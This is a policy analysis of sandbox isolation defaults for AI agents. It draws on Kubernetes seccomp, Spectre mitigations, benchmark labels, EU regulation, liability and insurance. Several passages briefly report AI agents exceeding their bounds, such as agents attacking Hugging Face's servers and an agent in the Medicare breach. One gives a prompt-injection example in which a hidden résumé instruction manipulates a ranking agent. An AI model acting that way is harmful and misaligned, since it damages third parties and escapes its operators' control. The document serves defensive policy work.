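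An agent platform could copy the Android approach by using microVMs for tasks that handle credentials or customer data and a lighter boundary for the rest. The desktop launch is less comparable because Google paid for five years of engineering, but the extra memory was on users' own computers. A hosted agent platform has to pay for that memory itself or charge customers for it. Spectre also made the threat seem more urgent just as the feature became practical, so the launch doesn't show that low overhead alone would have been enough.

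### The Kubernetes system-call filter

Seccomp is a Linux feature that blocks selected system calls, so a hostile program has less of the kernel to attack. The programs that run containers come with a default list of calls to block, but Kubernetes left the filter off unless someone requested it for a workload. Kubernetes (2021) defended this as good for compatibility but acknowledged that it made unfiltered workloads more likely, "which should be fixed in the long term."

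Kubernetes added a way to apply seccomp to all workloads by default, but administrators still have to turn it on for each machine. Once they do, workloads on that machine get the filter unless they specify otherwise. *KEP-2413* proposed the feature in 2021, a test version was released that August, and it became stable in version 1.27 in 2023. In the discussion under Kubernetes' *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default*, one contributor changed the proposal's title to make clear that the default would stay the same. Another asked whether the filter might become "literally" the default and was told it wouldn't, because an upgrade could then break existing workloads. In *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true*, a security check for Kubernetes machines, Tenable still tells administrators to turn the feature on.

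Performance was a smaller concern. The proposal describes the overhead of checking system calls as very low, although a suggested release note from Kubernetes warned that some workloads could slow down. One listed workaround was to turn off Spectre mitigations on certain kernel versions, so an administrator might remove one protection to recover the speed lost by adding another.

Testing was the larger burden. A program that needs a blocked call can fail, perhaps only when Kubernetes restarts it on a machine with the filter. The proposal therefore advises administrators to run each application's tests, look for blocked calls in the logs and enable the filter one machine at a time. Much of that work is the same whether or not a company has had security problems. Administrators also notice a broken application at once but may never learn about an attack that the filter would have stopped.

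*KEP-2413* doesn't report how many clusters use the option, so it can't be used to judge whether years of work on the feature changed much in practice. It does show that a protection can fail to become standard even when it is free and nearly as fast as running without it.

The comparison with agent platforms is close where customers already have working agents. When Tencent first moved its coding tests to gVisor, the pass rate fell by 1.6 percentage points until engineers fixed the faults. A platform that made such a switch overnight would get complaints from affected customers and little credit from the rest. A strong default is easiest to set at launch, when a platform has no existing workloads to break. An older platform could limit the new default to new projects.

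### Turning off Spectre and Meltdown mitigations

Meltdown, disclosed alongside Spectre, let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many processors. Linux developers responded by removing most of the kernel's memory from each program's view, which made system calls slower. In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, Gregg (2018) called these the largest kernel slowdowns he had ever seen.

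The slowdown from mitigations varied with the processor and the workload. Phoronix tested dozens of workloads on one Intel desktop processor for *The Current Intel Coffee Lake Mitigation Performance Impact With Linux 5.9* and found that, with mitigations on, the processor reached 88% of its unprotected performance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found little overall effect on its supercomputers, and some programs got faster because of firmware updates that came with the patches. Newer processors have some of the fixes built in, and *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) reports that hardware mitigations have tended to perform better than software ones.

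Linux turns on the main mitigations by default but lets an administrator disable them all with one start-up option, "mitigations=off". Several sources show who used it or was advised to:

- Novosielski (2018), in *Update on dealing with Spectre and Meltdown*, described a Rutgers University cluster that kept the mitigations on the machines where users log in and disabled them on the machines that run the calculations.
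- SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, told customers that they could disable mitigations on storage machines, with their security team's agreement. It advised keeping them on gateways that are open to the public.
- Larabel (2021), in *Is It Worthwhile Running Intel Alder Lake With mitigations=off?*, reported that some Linux users accepted the risk for more speed, particularly on Intel processors from 2018 or earlier.
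- NVIDIA's *Managing and Customizing TuneD Profiles* includes a sample configuration for training large language models that disables the mitigations "for maximum performance".

The pattern fits the decision rule, though this evidence doesn't show what share of Linux machines run without mitigations. People had most reason to disable protections on older processors, where they slowed performance the most, and on machines that strangers couldn't use, where disabling them carried less risk. Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* similarly suggests that administrators consider disabling the mitigations that protect the kernel if they run no untrusted programs.

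With agents, a machine can stop meeting that condition without anyone changing a setting. A company might reasonably disable mitigations on a cluster that only runs its own training software. If it later uses spare processors there to run code written by agents, the cluster is running untrusted programs with the mitigations still off. A platform could prevent this by refusing to start agent sandboxes on machines with the mitigations off.

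### Ubuntu's graphics mitigations

In 2025, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and Intel dropped the Spectre mitigations built into Intel's Compute Runtime, a package that lets programs use Intel graphics processors for general calculations. The change applied to everyone who used the package. McKee (2025), in *[ubuntu/noble-proposed] intel-compute-runtime 23.43.27642.40-1ubuntu3.1 (Accepted)* recorded the removal in a proposed update to Ubuntu 24.04.

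*Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the companies as saying that the kernel already mitigated Spectre, that people running modified kernels without the patches would get a warning, and that the extra protection no longer justified the lost speed. Removing it improved performance by 20%. Schneier, a security expert, agreed with the decision because these attacks are difficult and attackers have easier options. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel also disabled the mitigations in its own software, and that the remaining security risk was unknown.

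Performance pressure clearly led to weaker protection here, but the decision may well have been right, because the gain was large and the companies believed that another layer already covered the danger. An agent platform could use the same argument to remove a second layer around its microVMs. It would be a poor argument for replacing the microVMs with containers, since the microVM is the main boundary.

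The decision also shows that a default can weaken protection as easily as strengthen it. An administrator has to look up and type in "mitigations=off", but Ubuntu's users would get the faster, less protected package through an ordinary update.

### Paid extra, free request or standard setting

A platform can offer stronger isolation in three ways. The table gives examples of each, along with a calculation of how many of 100 customer teams would use it.

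| Design | Earlier software | Agent platforms | Teams using it (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid extra | No example among these cases | Lambda's separate microVMs for each end user | 20 |
| Free, on request | Kubernetes' seccomp option, full Site Isolation on Android | Nitro Sandboxes, Claude Code's sandbox | 40 |
| Standard, with an opt-out | Site Isolation on desktops, Linux's processor mitigations | Codex's sandbox | 80 |

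The calculation assumes that, out of 100 teams, 50 never look at their isolation settings and 20 have tools that strong isolation would break. Of the 50 that look, 10 can't use strong isolation. The other 40 would use it if it were free, and 20 of them would also pay for it. If strong isolation is on by default, the 20 teams whose tools it breaks turn it off, including those that had never looked at their settings, and the other 80 keep it.

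Removing the fee adds 20 teams, and making the feature standard adds another 40. These increases depend mostly on how many teams never look. If only 10 of the 100 never looked and the other proportions stayed the same, 36 teams would pay, 72 would take the free option and 80 would keep the standard one. Removing the fee would then add 36 teams, and changing the default would add only 8 more. In Prasakis's survey, 21 of the 42 coding-agent users without a sandbox had never considered using one, so the first scenario, in which half the teams never look, is more realistic for individual developers. Companies with security staff are probably closer to the second.

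When stronger isolation carries a fee instead of being the default, teams with little to protect can avoid its cost. But the fee also discourages teams whose breaches would mainly hurt other people, since they would be paying for someone else's safety. Making isolation free but optional solves only part of this problem, because those teams still have to spend time on testing and repairs.

Isolation defaults work badly when they break too many tools. If a platform's only opt-out turns off all isolation, a team that needs to run one incompatible program has to give up protection for everything else. Linux now lets administrators disable mitigations for particular kinds of attack instead of all at once, and Kubernetes lets them exempt a single workload from the default seccomp filter. A sandbox provider could let a customer move one task to a weaker boundary for a limited time while the customer's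 other tasks stay in microVMs.

Some platforms also can't use their strongest isolation for every workload yet. Moving every container into a Nitro Sandbox would break some AWS customers' programs, because the sandboxes can't use graphics processors directly. AWS could still make the sandboxes the default for new workloads that don't need a graphics processor.

The cases from earlier software can't show how many agent users would accept each design. Nitro Sandboxes launched only in November 2026, and Vaughan-Nichols reported their price and design but no uptake figures. Prasakis's survey and Anthropic's usage data describe what people do, but neither includes data on the same users before and after a change in the default isolation setting. A platform could fill this gap by publishing the share of its sandboxes that use each boundary before and after such a change, and how many customers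 opted out and why.

### Making isolation visible

Making stronger isolation the default helps customers who never think about isolation. Customers who compare providers need something other than a default, because they can see how fast a sandbox starts but not how well it is isolated.

Processor benchmarks had a similar problem after Spectre and Meltdown, because a computer could score better with its mitigations off. SPEC, a non-profit that publishes standard performance tests, responded by requiring anyone who submits a result for nine of its benchmarks to state whether the tested system was protected against Meltdown and two variants of Spectre. The answer must be "No" if a patch is installed but even partly disabled. The vendor must also support the configuration and recommend it for other programs, which makes it harder to build a system just for the test.

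SPEC reviews submissions and can ask for more information, but it doesn't test the systems itself and relies on companies to answer truthfully. The label also covers only three flaws. NVIDIA's *Platform Configuration*, a guide to benchmarking its systems, recommends a setting that stops Linux from filling newly allocated memory with zeros, and warns that its recommended settings may affect security. A sheet of settings for NVIDIA systems, published by SPEC, notes that disabling address randomization can make run times more consistent. Address randomization makes attacks harder by placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory. A vendor could change both settings and still answer "Yes" to all three of SPEC's questions.

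A label for agent sandboxes would have to cover more than the name of the boundary. It could report five things:

- **Boundary:** which kernel or language engine stands between the customer's code and the host, and how many of the kernel features used in past attacks the code can reach.
- **Reuse:** whether anything from one task or user is still there for the next.
- **Patching:** how many days the provider takes to install fixes for known escapes.
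- **Network and credentials:** which addresses new sandboxes can contact, and which access keys they hold.
- **Settings:** whether ordinary customers get all this by default and at the advertised price.

An outside tester can check some of these directly. To test for reuse, the tester could leave a harmless marker in each sandbox and look for it in later ones, using two customer accounts to detect sharing between customers. Suppose 5% of sandboxes contain something left over from an earlier test. The chance of finding at least one in 100 checks is then

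1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

ComputeSDK's burst test already requests 100 sandboxes at a time, so adding such a check would require little extra capacity. Patching is harder to test because customers can't inspect the host, so a label that covers patching would need an independent auditor, or at least a signed statement from the provider.

Vendors could game the results in several ways. They could run speed tests on containers and isolation tests on microVMs, so each published result should include both measurements from the same sandbox. They could treat the tester's account better, so the tester should buy ordinary accounts under names the vendor doesn't know. A vendor that knows where the markers are could delete only those, so the tester should vary their location and check memory and running programs too. Vendors could neglect whatever the label leaves out, as SPEC's three questions allow,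 so the list would need regular updates.

A yes-or-no label may also lead companies to stop at the lowest level that earns it, a weakness Kanai and Matsuura found in security ratings. Publishing the number of days each provider takes to install a patch would give a provider that takes 5 days an advantage over one that takes 50, even if both meet a 60-day standard.

Combining speed and isolation in one score would let a provider make up for weak isolation by being fast, and whoever set the weights would decide how much security customers should give up for speed. In ComputeSDK's burst test, a provider that is half a second slower on each of the three measured times scores 5 points lower out of 100. If isolation made up a tenth of a combined score, that gap would shrink to 4.5 points, and the slower provider would need an isolation score more than 45 points higher to rank above the faster one.

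Ranking services by speed within each level of isolation would be better. Customers could then choose the protection they need and the fastest service that provides it, and providers would have a reason to make strong isolation faster.

Such rankings would also need realistic workloads. When Reis and colleagues loaded one web page at a time in an otherwise empty browser, Site Isolation increased memory use by up to 89%. The increase was 9–13% for real users, who had several tabs open that could share processes. A sandbox benchmark that only starts an empty microVM and runs one trivial command would likewise exaggerate the overhead for agents that work for several minutes.

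## Liability, insurance, procurement and regulation

A team can leave its customers' losses out of the decision rule only while nobody makes it pay for them. Laws, contracts and insurance can add those losses to the team's own, and regulators can require a minimum level of protection. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest with such rules, though they mostly let companies choose their own isolation boundary.

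Four EU laws matter most. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The NIS2 Directive covers cloud companies, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies their duties under it. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who compensates people harmed by defective products.

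| Law | Whom it binds | Status on December 5, 2026 | Agent sandboxes it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products sold in the EU | Reporting duties apply, most others start December 11, 2027 | Installed ones, and some hosted ones that installed products depend on |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large cloud companies, among others | Rules for cloud companies in force since November 2024 | Hosted ones, through general security duties |
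| AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Only those of agents with high-risk uses |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 | Installed and hosted ones, for some kinds of harm to individuals |

### Secure defaults in the Cyber Resilience Act

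From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the EU market with "a secure by default configuration", unless the product is tailor-made and its business user has agreed otherwise. Makers must also ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit their attack surface and fix new vulnerabilities without delay. How these requirements apply depends on an assessment of the product's risks, and they are deliberately technology-neutral.

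A coding agent that a developer downloads is a product of this kind. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so Anthropic may have to show that the default configuration is secure without it. The company could argue that permission checks and auto mode provide enough protection. The Act doesn't settle whether they do, and a regulator might accept the argument for some uses but not others.

Saving money would be a poor defense under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. Under the guidance, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), makers are to judge risk against a regulatory threshold, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. This differs from the decision rule c < Δp × L, which allows a team to decline protection because it costs too much. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows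 how the Commission interprets the Act.

A company that breaks the main requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can impose the fine before anyone suffers a breach, without having to trace harm to a particular sandbox, which makes it useful against failures that victims never notice.

The Act covers a product already on the market before December 11, 2027 only if its maker substantially modifies it afterward, although the reporting duties apply anyway. An ordinary software update doesn't count as a substantial modification, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an update may count if it creates risks the maker hadn't foreseen, for example by materially changing data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. A coding agent could therefore receive small updates for years and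 come under the secure-default rule only when its maker adds a new way to connect to other services.

### Where the Act stops

Software that users only access remotely is outside the Act unless it supports a product they have installed. If someone uploads the sales spreadsheet to a chat service in a web browser, the sandbox that runs the script is probably outside the Act. If they instead use a desktop app that needs its maker's own cloud sandbox to chart the spreadsheet, the sandbox probably counts as part of the app.

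The answer may change again if the app's maker rents the sandbox from another company. The Act excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the responsibility of the product's maker. If two apps send the same script to equally weak sandboxes, the Act could therefore cover only the sandbox built by the app's own maker.

NIS2 fills part of this gap by covering cloud companies that generally have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. The Commission's 2024 regulation also binds other companies, including data center and managed service providers, according to the National Law Review. A start-up with 20 employees that rents out sandboxes can fall below NIS2's size threshold and outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Such a company may have the most to gain from weak isolation, because it has little reputation to lose and needs customers quickly.

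The Act also covers only products supplied on the EU market, so it excludes laboratories' internal sandboxes, such as DeepSeek's training platform and the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A secure-default rule for products would therefore not have applied to that attack, the most serious incident of the year.

The Act treats free and open-source software more lightly. It generally doesn't count software as on the market if nobody makes money from it, so a free agent such as OpenClaw could keep its sandbox off by default. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use has some duties but can't be fined under the Act, which may become relevant to gVisor once it belongs to the CNCF. A company that builds gVisor into a paid product is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it didn't write.

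### A draft standard that mentions microVMs

The Act lists hypervisors and the programs that run containers as "important" products, which must pass a stricter assessment than ordinary software. In one form of this assessment, an independent body examines the design and tests samples. Classification depends on a product's core function, so a coding agent that merely includes a sandbox would probably count as ordinary software, and its maker could assess it without outside help. Docker Sandboxes might count as an important product, because running virtual machines is much of what it does.

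ETSI, a European standards organization, is writing the detailed requirements for hypervisors and container programs. An April 2026 draft of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* (2026) set three levels of container isolation:

- For low-risk uses, the container program must separate containers with the operating system's own mechanisms.
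- For general business use, it must also be able to restrict containers' privileges and system calls.
- For critical uses, it must also support "hardened isolation environments", in which an attacker who takes over a container doesn't directly gain equivalent access to the host's kernel or to other containers.

The draft gave microVMs and user-space kernels as examples of hardened isolation. Its critical uses included platforms that run untrusted containers from different organizations, which describes many hosted agent services. At the same level, the draft required hypervisors to include protections against known side-channel attacks, which led AWS to disable simultaneous multithreading for Lambda.

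However, the draft included a note that containers didn't have to use hardened isolation by default. A container program could meet the standard by offering microVMs as an option, even if its customers never turned them on, much as Kubernetes offers a system-call filter that administrators have to enable. Because the standard would bind the program's maker, an agent platform could also buy a compliant program and run it with weak settings.

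A later ETSI draft puts "any usage of AI agents" out of scope. The phrase could mean agents that manage the virtual machines, agents whose code runs inside them, or both. If it means both, a maker couldn't rely on the standard for the use that most needs a strong boundary.

The text may still change. cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026) reported on November 11 that public comment had closed on all 17 ETSI drafts but a formal vote was still to come. If the EU recognizes the standard, regulators will start by assuming that products that follow it meet the requirements it covers, which CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* describes as a presumption of conformity. Coding agents that count as ordinary software will have to rely on more general standards, which are also unfinished.

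### The AI Act's delayed security duty

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. It doesn't specify an isolation boundary. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed it. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products.

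Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore be covered, while one that charts sales figures usually would not be. Isolation alone would not be enough for the ranking agent, because an instruction hidden in a résumé could get that applicant ranked first without the agent escaping its isolated environment.

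### Who pays when a sandbox fails

The Product Liability Directive covers more hosted services than the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the directive's preamble, as reproduced in the legislation collection Lexaris, software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and AI system providers count as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless.

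Several provisions help when harm is hard to trace to a sandbox. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies, an insecure default could therefore lead to both a fine and a stronger claim for damages. The company can rebut these presumptions.

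A company can't reduce its liability because an attacker contributed to the damage, and it can't use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person. It also remains liable for damage caused by its failure to provide a necessary security update for software under its control. If a company left a known escape in its commercial sandbox unpatched for a year, a claim against it would be promising. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault. A user who turned off a sandbox despite a clear warning might be at fault, but the company would find it harder to blame the user if it had left the sandbox off by default.

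The main weakness of the directive is the harm it leaves out. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Some examples show how much that removes:

- An agent deletes someone's family photos because of a defect in its sandbox. The owner may have a claim.
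- The agent corrupts a company's payroll file. The company has no claim under the directive.
- A hidden instruction makes the agent send private photos to a stranger. Copying data doesn't destroy or corrupt it, so the owner would have to show another kind of damage, such as a medically recognized psychological injury.
- An agent breaks into another company's servers, as at Hugging Face. That company has no claim under the directive.

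Other laws may still apply. For example, EU data protection law gives people a separate right to compensation for unlawful use of their personal data. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The illustrative team from earlier shows how much liability would be needed to change its choice. Stronger isolation costs it $20,000 a year and cuts the probability of a breach by 1.5 percentage points, so it buys the protection only if a breach would cost it more than

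$20,000 ÷ 0.015 = $1.33 million

The team would lose $1 million itself, and its customers would lose another $3 million. Liability therefore has to transfer about 11% of the customers' losses to the team before it would buy stronger isolation. Suppose the directive covers a fifth of those losses, and half of the people entitled to compensation trace the harm and claim. The team would then pay 10% of the customers' losses, or $300,000. Stronger isolation would be worth $19,500 a year to the team, slightly too little to change its decision. Better evidence could raise the share of people who claim, and at 60% the team would buy the protection.

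### Reporting rules and Australia's response

Australia's government has focused on incidents instead of products. After the Medicare breach, it commissioned a rapid review, and on November 10, 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as a firm plan, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Such reports could cover misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age.

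The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offense. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) describes this as a possible change to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Depending on its wording, the offense could make a company's precautions, including its sandboxes, network rules and monitoring, central to its defense. Such an offense would suit the Medicare case better than a rule about isolation boundaries, because a stronger boundary would not have stopped the agent. The government didn't release the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the review examined how OpenAI had confined the agent.

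The EU's existing reporting duty would probably not cover a similar breach. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect those products' security, with a first warning due within 24 hours. An agent could attack a government website without damaging its maker's product, and the maker might then have nothing to report. Australia's wording is broader because it covers the agent's own behavior.

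Mandatory reports would also help teams estimate risk, which they can't do from the incidents that companies choose to publish. Each report would need to state the isolation boundary, whether the sandbox had been reused, and what network access and credentials the agent had. The regulator would also need to know how many agent tasks ran safely.

Similar federal rules look unlikely in the United States for now. On November 19, 2026, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). American companies will still have to follow EU law when they sell to Europeans.

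### Insurance

Insurance could strengthen or weaken a team's incentive to isolate its agents, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a policy covers 80% of the illustrative team's own $1 million loss, and the insurer charges every customer the same premium. The team then has only $200,000 at stake, so stronger isolation is worth $3,000 a year to it instead of $15,000.

An insurer that can check the team's isolation could offer a discount for stronger isolation, which would save the insurer 0.015 × $800,000 = $12,000 a year. If the insurer passed on the full saving, the benefit to the team would return to $15,000, still less than the $20,000 cost. Insurance against a team's own losses therefore can't give the team a reason to prevent losses that fall on other people.

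Insurance works better when combined with liability. If the law made the team compensate its customers in full and the policy covered those claims, stronger isolation would save the insurer another 0.015 × $3 million = $45,000 a year. The team could then gain up to $60,000 a year from stronger isolation, which equals the total benefit to the team and its customers.

A policy that excluded losses caused by AI would make the team bear its own losses again. That would restore its incentive to prevent them, but it could also leave victims unpaid. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank can't pay $3 million in claims, and it has less reason to prevent the largest losses because it can't lose more than it has. A condition in the policy could be more useful than an exclusion. For example, the insurer could cover breaches only if the team gives each user a separate sandbox and installs fixes for known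 sandbox escapes within a week.

Insurers would have trouble pricing such conditions because, like everyone else, they lack the breach data. They would at least see claims from many teams, including claims that never become public, and could collect details of each team's isolation when the team applies for cover.

### Contracts and purchasing rules

Companies can still divide losses between themselves by contract. Suppose an agent company rents sandboxes from a start-up, and a defect in a sandbox destroys a user's personal files. Under the Product Liability Directive, the user may be able to claim the full amount from either company. Whichever company pays can then try to recover money from the other.

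The directive also lets a company waive that recovery by contract, but only when it builds a small supplier's software into its product. This helps small sandbox makers that couldn't survive a large claim, but it also removes some of their reason to isolate well. The agent company then has more reason to inspect a sandbox before buying it, since it will bear the whole loss.

Responsibility for separating end users is easiest to overlook when a platform sells isolation as an option. AWS lets developers pay to keep their end users in separate Lambda microVMs. If a developer declines and one user's script corrupts another's files, AWS can say that it kept its own customers separate. A clear contract would state which company must separate end users, so that neither assumes the other has done it.

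Large buyers can demand stronger security than the law requires. The Cyber Resilience Act prevents EU countries from setting stricter market-wide rules on the matters it covers, but it lets any public or private organization set stricter requirements for what it buys. Countries can also require important organizations covered by NIS2 to use products with stronger security. A hospital could therefore refuse an agent service that meets the legal minimum but uses the same sandbox for different patients' records.

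If a hospital's purchase contract requires only that the supplier use microVMs, the supplier could run every department's work in the same microVM. The hospital would be better protected by a contract that required a clean sandbox for every task, set a deadline for installing fixes, listed the permitted network addresses, and gave the hospital the right to test for leftover data. Such terms can also help smaller customers if the supplier decides that running one well-isolated service for all customers is simpler than running two.

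### Naming a technology, requiring an outcome or assigning liability

A law that required a microVM for every hosted agent task would be easy to understand and quick to inspect for. It would also relieve competitors such as platforms A and B of the pressure to weaken isolation, since neither could win business by switching to containers.

But a rule that names a specific isolation boundary can become obsolete, as the 2026 escapes from ordinary virtual machines suggest, or fail to address the real weakness. A rule requiring microVMs would exclude gVisor and Cloudflare's isolates even where they work well, while allowing an operator to reuse one unpatched microVM for a thousand tasks. Lawmakers would also need to make exceptions for work that requires a graphics processor.

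Requiring an outcome rather than a specific technology avoids much of this. The ETSI draft described what an attacker should be unable to reach and mentioned microVMs only as an example. A company could meet that requirement with a new technology without waiting for lawmakers to approve it.

Outcomes are harder to test, though. If 100 platforms went a year without an escape, each could still have a yearly risk of up to about 3%, higher than the illustrative team's 2% with weak isolation. A regulator would therefore have to rely on partial tests, such as checks for leftover files, and companies could game those as easily as a security label.

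Liability lets each company decide how strongly to isolate its agents, and the company knows its own costs and workloads best. A platform that handles harmless calculations could use lighter isolation, while one that handles bank details could pay for stronger isolation. No regulator has to predict which technology will be safest. But liability works only if victims notice the harm, trace it to the right company and find that it can pay. Even then, a court may not decide the case until years after the company chose its sandbox.

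Audits and paperwork also tend to favor large cloud companies. Suppose compliance costs any platform $50,000 a year. A platform that runs a million tasks a month would pay 0.4 cents per task, while one that runs 10,000 would pay 42 cents, ten times what a ten-minute task costs in an AWS Lambda MicroVM. EU regulators must consider a company's size when they set fines, but a small company still has to meet the requirements. Free test tools and ready-made configurations would reduce that burden without lowering protection.

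Strict rules for hosted services could also lead users to run agents on their own laptops instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a breach is 2% on a weakly isolated service, 0.5% on a strongly isolated one and 5% on a laptop with no sandbox. A rule that required strong isolation on every weakly isolated service would increase total breaches if it drove more than a third of users to unsandboxed laptops. The secure-default rule reduces this danger for commercial agents, but not for free ones that fall outside the law.

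The best design therefore depends on where the agent runs. For hosted services that run strangers' code on shared machines, the most promising option is an outcome requirement with regular tests, because customers can't inspect the isolation and may never trace a leak. For agents on a user's laptop, a secure default requires less effort from the user and is easy for a regulator to check. A laboratory that runs agents for its own research doesn't sell a sandbox that a regulator could set rules for, so liability and mandatory reports are better suited to the harm its agents do to outsiders.
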